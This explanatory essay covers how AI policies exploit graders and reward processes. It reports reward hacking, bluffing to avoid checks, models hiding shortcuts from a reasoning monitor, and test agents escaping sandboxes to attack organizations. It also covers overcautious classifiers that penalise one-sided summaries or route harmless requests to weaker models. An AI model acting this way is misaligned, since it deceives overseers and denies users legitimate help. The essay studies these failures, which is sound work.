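Rigging can lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse under every reward function it could learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the agent 1 point, whichever career is right. Asking the father then scores higher in both cases, by 10 to 9 if banker is the right career and by 1 to 0 if doctor is. The agent still asks the mother, because doing so makes it a banker with 9 points, while asking the father makes it a doctor with 1.

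Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They proved that if a process is unriggable, the best strategy never does this. They also proved that a process is riggable if and only if the best strategy would do it under some relabeling of the reward functions. A relabeling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. So a riggable process may not cause this loss with its current reward functions, but it would with some others.

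A grader can reward a worse answer if the flaw changes which standard the grader applies. Suppose an answer would score 0.5 under a strict standard and 0.9 under a lenient one, and a clumsy introduction would lower its score by 0.05 under either. If the introduction also moves the answer from the strict category to the lenient one, the answer scores 0.85 instead of 0.5.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that the reward is for a white win remains one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and then loses.

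A developer who monitored only the share of answers in each category could miss a similar swap. If the grader increasingly judged weak proofs as essays and weak essays as proofs, those shares might not change.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid that contained both parents, and money and a stethoscope to represent two careers. Each move subtracted 0.1 points, and the correct career was the one the mother would name. In one version, both parents would have said doctor. An agent that could influence its reward function avoided asking either of them. Without an answer, its reward function remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9 under that mixture. Its true reward was −0.1, while an agent that could not influence its reward function scored 0.9.

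A conversational assistant could learn to avoid asking questions for the same reason. If a user's answer about other medicines would lead the grader to apply a strict medical standard, an assistant that never asks may keep its more lenient classification.

In a version where each parent was equally likely to name either career, the agent asked the father because he was closer. By its own measure, it earned 5.2, but its true reward was 2.45 because the father often disagreed with the mother. The agent with an uninfluenceable process walked farther to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

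The paper's remedy is *counterfactual*, meaning it relies on what would have happened under some fixed default behavior. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to instructions in an envelope. An agent that must follow what someone wrote an hour ago cannot change its instructions. If it must follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write them itself. If it must follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a new message.

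A grader could apply this idea by having a fixed reference model answer each prompt, classifying the task from that answer, and then grading the policy's answer by the standard for that class. The classification could still use information that appears only in answers, but the policy's wording would not affect it.

The remedy requires someone to choose a sensible default and define the process carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Their theorems concern an agent that knows how the process works and plans accordingly. The label term creates a similar pressure without any planning, but training may not find the best way to exploit the term.

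### Exploiting graders under a fixed standard

Most experiments on reward hacking keep the standard fixed and study mistaken verdicts. They show how readily a policy learns to exploit a grader's mistakes and which mistakes do the most harm, but they do not show a policy changing how its output is classified.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel.

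Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had just started to receive credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

| Subject | Verifier used in training | New credit rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
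| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A rising share could partly reflect slower learning, because chance errors by the verifier will account for more of the new credit once the policy has made the easy improvements. But results on a separate test, HealthBench, also suggest real harm. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

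Both verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36.0% of these mistakes, the verifier gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them. In 34.6%, it treated an unstated point as stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related but different point.

The result is compatible with Plesner and colleagues' finding that training can tolerate mistaken verdicts, because the exception they found was also a very weak verifier. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on about 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria.

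Even when the policy was trained with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubrics preferred it to the original model, while judges without rubrics preferred the original. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A category can be lenient because its rubric omits certain faults, so a policy could benefit from being routed to that category even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

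*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in a small, artificial task. A model with half a billion parameters had to convert six digits into twelve using a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve. Each prompt also included a hint with the last two digits right but an error in the earlier ones, so copying the hint always passed.

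| Share of test answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

These figures are averages over five runs of only 20 training rounds each. The collapse was fast partly because Moya and colleagues had already taught the model to copy the hint in some of its examples. The experiment shows how strongly training can amplify an existing shortcut, but it doesn't show how often a model would discover one.

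They also proved that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem. The record contains only the prompts, answers, verdicts and everything computed from them, so if the verifier accepts a set of answers, the record looks the same whether or not they are correct. By the same reasoning, if a grader labels thousands of answers as creative writing, its logs cannot show whether those labels are right, and someone has to check a sample independently. In the digit task, checking about a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to correct training raised correctness to 95.2%.

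In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) damaged one part of a grader at a time to see which faults mattered. A set of access rules decided whether to allow or block an action, based on ten features such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model being trained had to explain each decision by naming the features behind it. A program could work out exactly which features mattered, so the researchers could compare the training score with the true score. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

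| Grader used in training | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats related features as interchangeable | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads each feature with a 15% chance | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to explain the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

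The grader that checked whether the named features were enough did the most damage. Naming extra features never lowered the score it gave, so the policy named more of them. In one run, the average number of named features rose from 5.1 to 8.6, and the grader's score approached its maximum while the true score fell.

Making the categories coarser did little harm in one run. In the other, the policy finished 0.10 below the exact grader's run with the same random seed, but the difference was only 0.01 when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software. This suggests that imprecise categories can be tolerable when they rarely change which answer wins. However, the categories were groups of features within one task, so the experiment did not test what happens when a policy can choose between categories of task.

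The grader with a missing rule is closer to one that applies the wrong standard to some prompts. Deleting a rule changed at most about 10% of decisions, and the policy could not change which cases were affected. Both runs finished within the range of the exact grader. This fits the idea that an error is less dangerous when the policy cannot control where it occurs, though the small number of affected cases may also explain the result.

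In the main experiment, errors that gave answers too much credit did about 2.3 times as much damage as errors that gave too little, for the same amount of misranking. Giving too much credit was still worse when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work, but the exact size of the difference was uncertain. If the same is true of labels, wrongly sending answers to a lenient category will do more harm than wrongly sending them to a strict one.

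The number of prompts on which a trick works also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and some wrong ones. They varied the number of problems on which the verifier accepted the same wrong answer, while keeping its overall error rate constant.

At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and 16% when it worked on all 64. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others too. The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and half of them ended below the starting level. The learning rate also affected whether hacking rose or fell overall, but at every rate that gave stable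 training, hacking ended higher when wrong answers were widely accepted. A phrase that brings a lenient label on many kinds of prompt is therefore probably easier to learn than one that works on a few.

### Evidence about the label itself

There is very little direct evidence that training shifts a grader's classification. None of these experiments recorded which category of task a grader assigned to a policy's answers before and after training. Two others come closer. In one, the policy's own statement determined how the grader checked it, and in the other, the researchers tracked categories during training.

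In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short Python programs were correct. If the model answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the program failed, and it received a reward of r if a checker confirmed the failure. If it answered "correct", it received a reward of b without any check, even when the program was buggy. The model's verdict therefore determined whether its answer faced a strict test or none.

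Suppose the program is buggy, and the model finds a valid failing input in a fraction s of its attempts. An honest attempt earns s · r on average, and a bluff earns b. If the model bluffs slightly more often, its average reward changes by (b − s · r) times the increase. This is the label term, with the unchecked route as A and the checked route as B. Honesty pays when

s · r ÷ b > 1.

One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. If r is 1, honesty is the better strategy when b is 0.5, but bluffing is better when b is 0.9.

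Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven settings that covered programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In the mathematics setting, the model could earn a reward without a check by answering "I don't know". No run above the threshold in any setting ended with the model almost always taking the unchecked route. Runs well below the threshold usually ended in bluffing.

Just below the threshold, a model could recover by improving at the honest task. On one type of logic puzzle, with the ratio at 0.95, four runs drifted toward bluffing and then recovered until the models were honest on 68% to 85% of the relevant puzzles. Four comparison runs started with the same average reward but rewarded honest attempts at random, so improving did not increase the reward, and all four collapsed. The training method does not divide by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold,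 according to the paper.

Setting the reward for the checked route too high caused the opposite problem. When the ratio was 3, two models judged only 45% and 52% of the correct programs to be correct, because the reward for finding bugs also led them to report bugs in programs that had none. Similarly, a developer who raises the reward for a strict category to stop policies from avoiding it could attract answers that don't belong there.

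On one set of logic puzzles, a simple test of the model's internal state could still identify the true answer after training had reduced the model to bluffing. Training had changed what the model reported but had not erased the information it needed to answer honestly.

These results are strong evidence that a policy will move toward the more generous route when its own statement determines the route. They are weaker evidence for cases where a separate classifier chooses the route, because that classifier could read the prompt, ignore the policy's description of its work and sometimes prevent the shift.

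Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, tracked categories of answer while training a model to propose improvements to software. Each proposal belonged to a family of methods, such as changing the formula that a recommendation system minimizes during training. A verifier predicted how useful the proposal would be. Group-relative training made the most common family more dominant, and the effect was larger with more accurate verifiers:

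| Verifier's accuracy at ranking pairs | Share of proposals in the largest family |
|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

Most of the change was not visible in the wording of the proposals. Measures of variety in wording changed by 2% to 8% during training, while measures of variety in method changed by 18% to 29%. Representing the families more equally in the training data made little difference.

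Zou and colleagues explain the shift by dividing each advantage into two parts. The first compares a proposal with others in its family, and the second reflects the difference between the families' average scores. In the example with one generous label in a group of four, the entire advantage comes from the difference between families. A more accurate verifier does not remove that difference and may make training follow it more closely.

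However, the same verifier judged every family, and some families may have contained more useful ideas. The experiment shows that training moves answers toward higher-scoring categories, but not that a policy got a grader to use a different standard.

A model in training could also shift the classification without the classifier making a mistake. If creative writing has a more generous standard than medical advice, the model could start answering medical questions with poems, and a grader that reads the answers could correctly label them as creative writing. Catching this would require comparing the labels with what users had asked for, since the labels would fit the answers.

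A direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy on the same prompts. The grader would label each task from the prompt alone for one copy, and after reading the answer for the other. People who saw only the prompts could then judge which labels were right. If the second copy's answers moved steadily toward lenient categories while these people's labels stayed the same, the cause would be the grader's access to the answers.

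## How the law treats parties who pick their own category

Judges chose the labels in the conflict-of-laws cases, but elsewhere in law the party being judged often writes the description that decides which rules apply. A plaintiff chooses which claims to bring, a taxpayer chooses how to structure a sale, and under the European Union's AI Act a developer makes the first decision about whether its own product is high-risk. These parties usually know what each label is worth to them, and many pay advisers to help them get the one they want, whereas an AI model in training can drift toward a lenient label without any plan.

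### Choosing a court by choosing the claims

The United States has both state and federal courts. If someone sues in state court over a claim that arises under federal law, the defendant can usually move the case to federal court, a step called *removal*. A plaintiff who wants to stay in state court therefore has a reason to rely only on state law.

Judges generally let parties pick their own category. Under the *well-pleaded complaint rule*, they look for a federal question in the plaintiff's own complaint and ignore the defenses. In *Caterpillar Inc v. Williams* (1987), workers sued in a state court for breach of their individual employment contracts, and the company argued that federal law overrode those claims. The Supreme Court held that the company could not move the case to federal court. A federal defense is normally not enough to do so, even if both sides agree that it is the only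 real issue.

The *artful pleading* doctrine limits the plaintiff's choice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, calls it a narrow exception. Troutman's *Well Pleaded Complaint Rule*, a law firm's guide, says the doctrine applies when Congress has either completely replaced the state claim with a federal one or expressly allowed defendants to remove that type of state claim to federal court. Even then, the guide warns, defendants often lose the argument.

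An employee named Berera sued her employer for "unpaid wages". Her complaint never mentioned FICA, the federal payroll tax, but as Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Federal Questions, Removal and Remand* recounts, the courts decided that she was really complaining about excessive withholding of that tax. Reclassifying her complaint this way ended her case, because federal law required her to file a claim with the tax authority before suing.

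Ragazzo, a law professor, argues that the exception violates both the plaintiff's right to choose the claims and the rule against removal based on a federal defense. *In Defense of Complete Preemption* (2007) replies that the exception makes the system symmetrical, because plaintiffs cannot force a case into federal court by predicting a federal defense and so should not be able to keep a federal claim out by giving it a state name. This reply works best when federal law has replaced the state claim, because a court can then decide what the claim is without deciding whether the plaintiff meant to evade anything.

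In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, the Supreme Court gave plaintiffs more control over whether their cases stay in federal court. Anastasia Wullschleger sued a maker of prescription dog food in a Missouri court. Her complaint relied on state consumer and antitrust law and on the FDCA, the federal food and drug statute, so the company removed the case to federal court. Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Holds That Post-Removal Amendment of Complaint Can Destroy Federal Jurisdiction* (2025) describes how she then deleted every reference to the federal statute and asked to return to state court.

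In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously held that once a plaintiff deletes the federal claims, the federal court loses its power over the remaining state claims and must send the case back to state court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Royal Canin U.S.A., Inc. v. Wullschleger*. The ruling rejected the view of nine federal appeals courts, which had held that jurisdiction depended on the complaint at the time of removal, according to Winston & Strawn's *The Master of the Complaint*. FBT Gibbons' *Dog Doesn't Hunt After Plaintiff Drops Federal Claim* quotes Justice Kagan calling the plaintiff "the master of the complaint".

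The Court left in place a limit from a 1938 decision. It applies to cases that are in federal court only because the parties come from different states and the plaintiff has claimed a large enough sum. Once such a case has been removed from state court, the plaintiff generally cannot send it back by reducing the sum.

Courts have good reasons to tolerate this much choice. A plaintiff who drops a claim gives up whatever she might have won on it. Reading the complaint is also quicker than investigating each plaintiff's hidden motives. And the choice changes less than it seems to, because a federal court would have applied state law to Wullschleger's state claims anyway. By contrast, a policy that shifts its label can change the standard itself, not just who applies it, and may give up nothing.

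### Substance over form

Courts are less tolerant of parties choosing their own labels in tax, where a label can directly change how much someone owes. The leading American case is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held about $133,000 worth of shares in a second company. If her company had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. She wanted to pay the lower tax on a capital gain.

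In September 1928 Gregory set up a third company, Averill. Three days later her own company transferred the shares to Averill, and three days after that she dissolved Averill, received the shares and sold them. Averill never did any other business. The tax statute exempted distributions of stock made as part of a corporate "reorganization", and each step matched the statute's definition of that word.

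Gregory lost. Justice Sutherland accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, so her motive did not decide the case. He asked instead whether the statute was meant to cover what she had done. Congress had written the exemption for companies reorganizing their business, and Averill had no business to reorganize. Lawyers call this approach *substance over form*.

Later courts turned the approach into several related tests, and Congress wrote one of them into the tax code in 2010. Where the test applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax. If the transaction fails the test, the taxpayer owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts. The higher rate gives taxpayers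 a reason to disclose doubtful arrangements.

The main objection is that people can no longer rely on the words of the law. The first tribunal to hear Gregory's case ruled for her on that ground, reasoning that judges should read the statute literally because Congress had drafted it in such detail. In 1935 Britain's highest court took a similar view in the Duke of Westminster's case. The Duke could not deduct his gardener's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments promised in a formal deed. He signed such a deed, and the gardener kept working and was expected to accept the payments in place of most of his wages. The judges allowed the deduction. Lord Tomlin warned that a search for "substance" would replace law with judges' discretion.

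The objection is a serious one, since someone who has followed every word of a statute may still lose. But the literal approach can also be unfair, because two employers who pay the same gardener the same weekly amount for the same work can owe different amounts of tax if only one of them could afford the deed. Since 1981, British courts have moved away from the Duke's case, and they now often consider a planned series of steps as a whole.

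David Weisbach (1999), a tax scholar, questioned whether literal rules even provide the certainty their supporters want. He argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* that in most areas of law, a simple rule can get unusual cases wrong without much harm, because those cases stay unusual. Taxpayers, however, look for the cases a rule treats too generously and copy them. Lawmakers respond with more rules, and the law becomes so complicated that few people can understand it. A general standard against abuse lets the rules stay simple. Training can likewise turn a rare phrase that misleads a grader into a common one.

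### Where to draw the line

A substance test helps when the label plainly doesn't fit, but it helps less when an arrangement lies between two categories, such as an investment that is partly a loan and partly a share in the company. In another 1999 article, *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, Weisbach criticized the usual method of asking which category the arrangement resembles more, because the concepts often give no answer. He proposed comparing how people would respond to each possible line and choosing the one that causes the least waste.

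A line between tax categories causes waste when people adopt an arrangement they would not otherwise want in order to cross it. Less is wasted when few people can easily cross, so lawmakers should generally keep close substitutes on the same side. This is hard for a judge, who sees one case and has little evidence of how thousands of other taxpayers would react. A grader's developer has an easier task, because it can reword many answers and count how often the grader's label changes.

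In *Regulatory Arbitrage*, Victor Fleischer (2010) defines the term as exploiting the gap between what a deal does economically and how the law treats it. Planners weigh the saving against the fees, worse business terms and reputational damage that come with moving the deal away from the form they would otherwise prefer. Well-advised people can often keep these drawbacks small, which leaves everyone else with more of the regulatory burden. A lawmaker who cannot find a better place for the line between legal categories may therefore still be able to make it harder to cross.

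How much a party gains by changing category also matters. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), Adam Kolber called a law *bumpy* if a small change in the facts can cause a large change in the consequences, and *smooth* if the consequences change gradually. Negligence law is bumpy. A driver who was just careless enough to count as negligent pays for all the harm, while one who was slightly more careful pays nothing. Kolber found this puzzling because the reasons for holding people liable usually vary by degree. A jump can still be justified if measuring the degree would cost too much or cause too many errors.

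Suppose a company pays its investors $100,000 a year and its tax rate is 20%. Some of the payments are fixed, like interest, and the rest depend on profits, like dividends. Under a rule with a jump, the company can deduct the whole $100,000 if at least 50% of it is fixed, and nothing otherwise. Under a graduated rule, it can deduct only the fixed part. Fixed payments make the company's finances riskier, and each percentage point added to the fixed share costs the company $500.

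| | Rule with a jump | Graduated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved with 48% fixed | $0 | $9,600 |
| Tax saved with 50% fixed | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra saving from moving to 50% | $20,000 | $400 |
| Cost of moving | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Net result of moving | +$19,000 | −$600 |

Under the rule with a jump, every company that starts above 10% but below the line profits by moving to 50%. Under the graduated rule, each point a company moves saves it $200 but costs it $500, so no company moves.

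The graduated rule works only because changing the fixed share is expensive. If a company could raise that share by rewording a contract, at a cost of $100 a point, it would do so until all its payments were fixed. Under the rule with a jump, it would stop at 50%. A grader that averages the scores from two standards is using a graduated rule. Averaging removes the large gain at the boundary, but rewording usually takes a policy little effort, so a smaller incentive to move the label remains at every point on the scale.

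### Developers who classify their own systems

The AI Act puts strict duties on *high-risk* systems, such as managing risks, keeping records and providing for human oversight. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as it does recruitment and credit scoring. But Article 6(3) lets the developer, which the Act calls the provider, decide that a listed system poses no significant risk. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, or do preparatory work.

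The exception never covers a system that profiles people. *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* explains that a tool cannot use the exception if it scores or ranks job candidates, even if a person reviews the results. So the same recruitment software could qualify or not, depending on how the provider sets it up.

A provider that relies on the exception has to write down its reasoning before releasing the system and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, simplifies the registration but keeps both duties. National authorities can ask to see the written reasoning, reclassify the system, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

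There is no record yet of how well this works. The same amendment delayed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028.

The registration duty covers only providers that admit their system has a listed use and then claim the exception. A provider that describes its product as something else entirely has nothing to register. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses this gap with a version of substance over form. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk.

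The draft also stops providers from splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. According to the law firm Freshfields, authorities would assess connected systems, including agents that work together, as a whole, and would exempt only parts that are truly separate and do procedural or preparatory work. The Supreme Court looked at Gregory's six days of transactions in a similar way.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, as EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports.

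Letting the provider choose the category first has some merit, because the provider knows the system best and regulators could not examine every product in advance. But the provider also gains the most from a lenient category, so the arrangement depends on how often authorities check the assessments and whether they can find systems that nobody registered.

### When agents escape from a test

A second dispute about self-description has begun, over whether the AI Act, which contains exemptions for research, covers attacks that AI models carried out during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

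Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a system or model on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and used only for scientific research. The July amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not these two exemptions.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2. Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on September 9 that the first requests for information had gone to companies that the Commission did not name. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab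 incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes both sides of the argument in the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official said that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

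Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of Article 2(8), which makes the exemption depend on what the developer has done with the model and does not mention the model's effects. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and this might help the Commission. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an accidental break-in at another company hardly fits that definition.

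The Commission may have a stronger argument if the developers were already using the models for their own work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that a company can put a system into service by using it internally, without selling it. Once a company builds its general-purpose model into such a system, the model also counts as on the market. Article 2(8) would then protect only the work done before internal use began. Pistillo accepts that the point is unsettled. A passage in the Act's preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

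The exemption for scientific research is narrower than it sounds. Pistillo reads "sole purpose" strictly, so a model that also helps to develop products would not qualify. Pistillo looks to the EU's rules on chemicals for the meaning of scientific research, and those rules require controlled conditions. An escape would not necessarily mean that the conditions were uncontrolled, because the test in the guidance on chemicals is whether measures were in place to limit exposure, and a laboratory can have such measures and still have an accident.

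The dispute differs from *Gregory* because nobody has shown that either company used the word "testing" to avoid the law, and both do seem to have been testing. Looking at the substance of the activity would therefore not necessarily favor the Commission, which has to show that the exemption ends when the activity gets out of control.

The readings also give developers different incentives. If everything before release is exempt, a company can avoid the Act's duties by keeping a powerful model in testing for longer. If the exemption depends on whether the model escapes, a company cannot know before a test whether the Act will cover it, even though any required risk assessment must be done before the escape. A cautious company would follow the Act in every dangerous test, which may be what the Commission wants, but the text does not clearly require this. Pistillo's reading avoids the uncertainty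 because a company knows when it starts using a model for its own work.

By December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. It was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January and suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

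## How a wrong classification harms good answers and their users

A wrong label can make a good answer lose even when nobody has tried to influence the classification. It can also affect users, because the model may learn the wrong priorities in training, or a deployed product may send a reasonable request to the wrong place.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, such as writing a program that prints the results a test expects without computing them.

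*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The policy could avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by not mentioning it. Giving it up would lose the reward on any problem the policy couldn't solve honestly, whereas not mentioning it lost no reward. This kind of penalty could also lower the score of an honest solution if the model considered a shortcut in its reasoning and rejected it, because the grader might penalize the mention alone.

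The 61% figure probably overstates how much less open the model became. If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, but mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the drop in hacking words would then have come from briefer mentions, or from fewer such words in reasoning about solutions that contained no hack.

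In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. This supports the view that the penalty caused the silence, although it is only one comparison. The rule against shortcuts was sensible but should have applied only to the solution. Applying it to the reasoning made the reasoning less useful for detecting cheating.

### Tests that accept only one correct solution

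SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real reports in open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the existing code, then writes a change that must pass tests hidden from the model. The broad standard is whether the change fixes the problem, but the tests come from the project's own fix, and some accept only solutions that resemble it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

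| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the problem doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of programs ignored Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A model could fix the tool correctly and still fail because it had called its function something else. Another problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematics library. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

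OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A perfect programmer marked wrong on all of them would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models passed flawed problems because they had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from later release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the problem did not clearly specify it. These tests therefore favored models that remembered the original fix over models that had worked out a different one.

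OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. According to OpenAI, this happened because developers had written many of the tests to check one particular change rather than to define what any correct solution must do.

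These audits concern benchmarks, but the same tests would also cause problems if they were used as training rewards. If all of a policy's solutions failed because the tests required a name that the problem didn't state, the policy would learn nothing from that problem under group-relative training. If one solution happened to use the name, training would reinforce that solution, even if another was better written.

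### Requests for one side of an argument

*Not All Queries Are Created Equal* describes a system that grades AI answers about politics and current events by sorting each query into a tier with its own standard. The system can then grade a summary of the Republican case against student-loan forgiveness on whether it faithfully presents that position, and an answer about whether the government should expand forgiveness on whether it gives the main arguments on both sides.

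In an early version, the developers told the classifier to choose the more demanding tier when the right tier was unclear, because they assumed that a stricter test of neutrality was safer. But when a user asked for a summary of the National Rifle Association's argument against banning assault weapons, the classifier treated the request as a debate because both the organization and the subject were divisive. The grader then took points off the answer for leaving out counterarguments that the user had not requested.

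The classifier also treated politically sensitive facts as disputed. The question of which countries recognized Palestine in 2024 has a definite answer, but the classifier kept moving questions like it into tiers where answers were expected to present more than one side.

The developers replaced the rule with a question about the user's purpose, namely whether the user's question would remain unanswered if the grader ignored the more contentious part of the query. Someone asking about the financial effect of illegal immigration on Texas border towns wants an economic analysis, which can be complete without a debate about immigration policy. But if the user asks whether the United States should build a border wall, they are asking for that debate.

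The revised classifier agreed with human experts on 96% of more than 500 real queries, which leaves about 20 errors. This is a good result overall, but it does not show how well the system handles requests for one viewpoint. If 40 of 500 queries were of that kind and half of the 20 errors fell among them, the classifier would misclassify a quarter of those requests. The result may also not last, because adding one clarifying instruction could change the classification of a dozen other queries.

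If developers used the early classifier in training, the model being trained would probably learn to add counterarguments to one-sided summaries. A student preparing to argue against the NRA would then have to separate the NRA's arguments from the model's objections to them.

### Legitimate questions sent to a weaker model

A classification can also determine which model answers a request. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback* and says it tells the user each time.

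Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it doesn't show the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. Fallback rates also differed widely between users. At launch, most requests about biology or chemistry fell back, so a biologist could encounter the safeguard constantly while a novelist never saw it.

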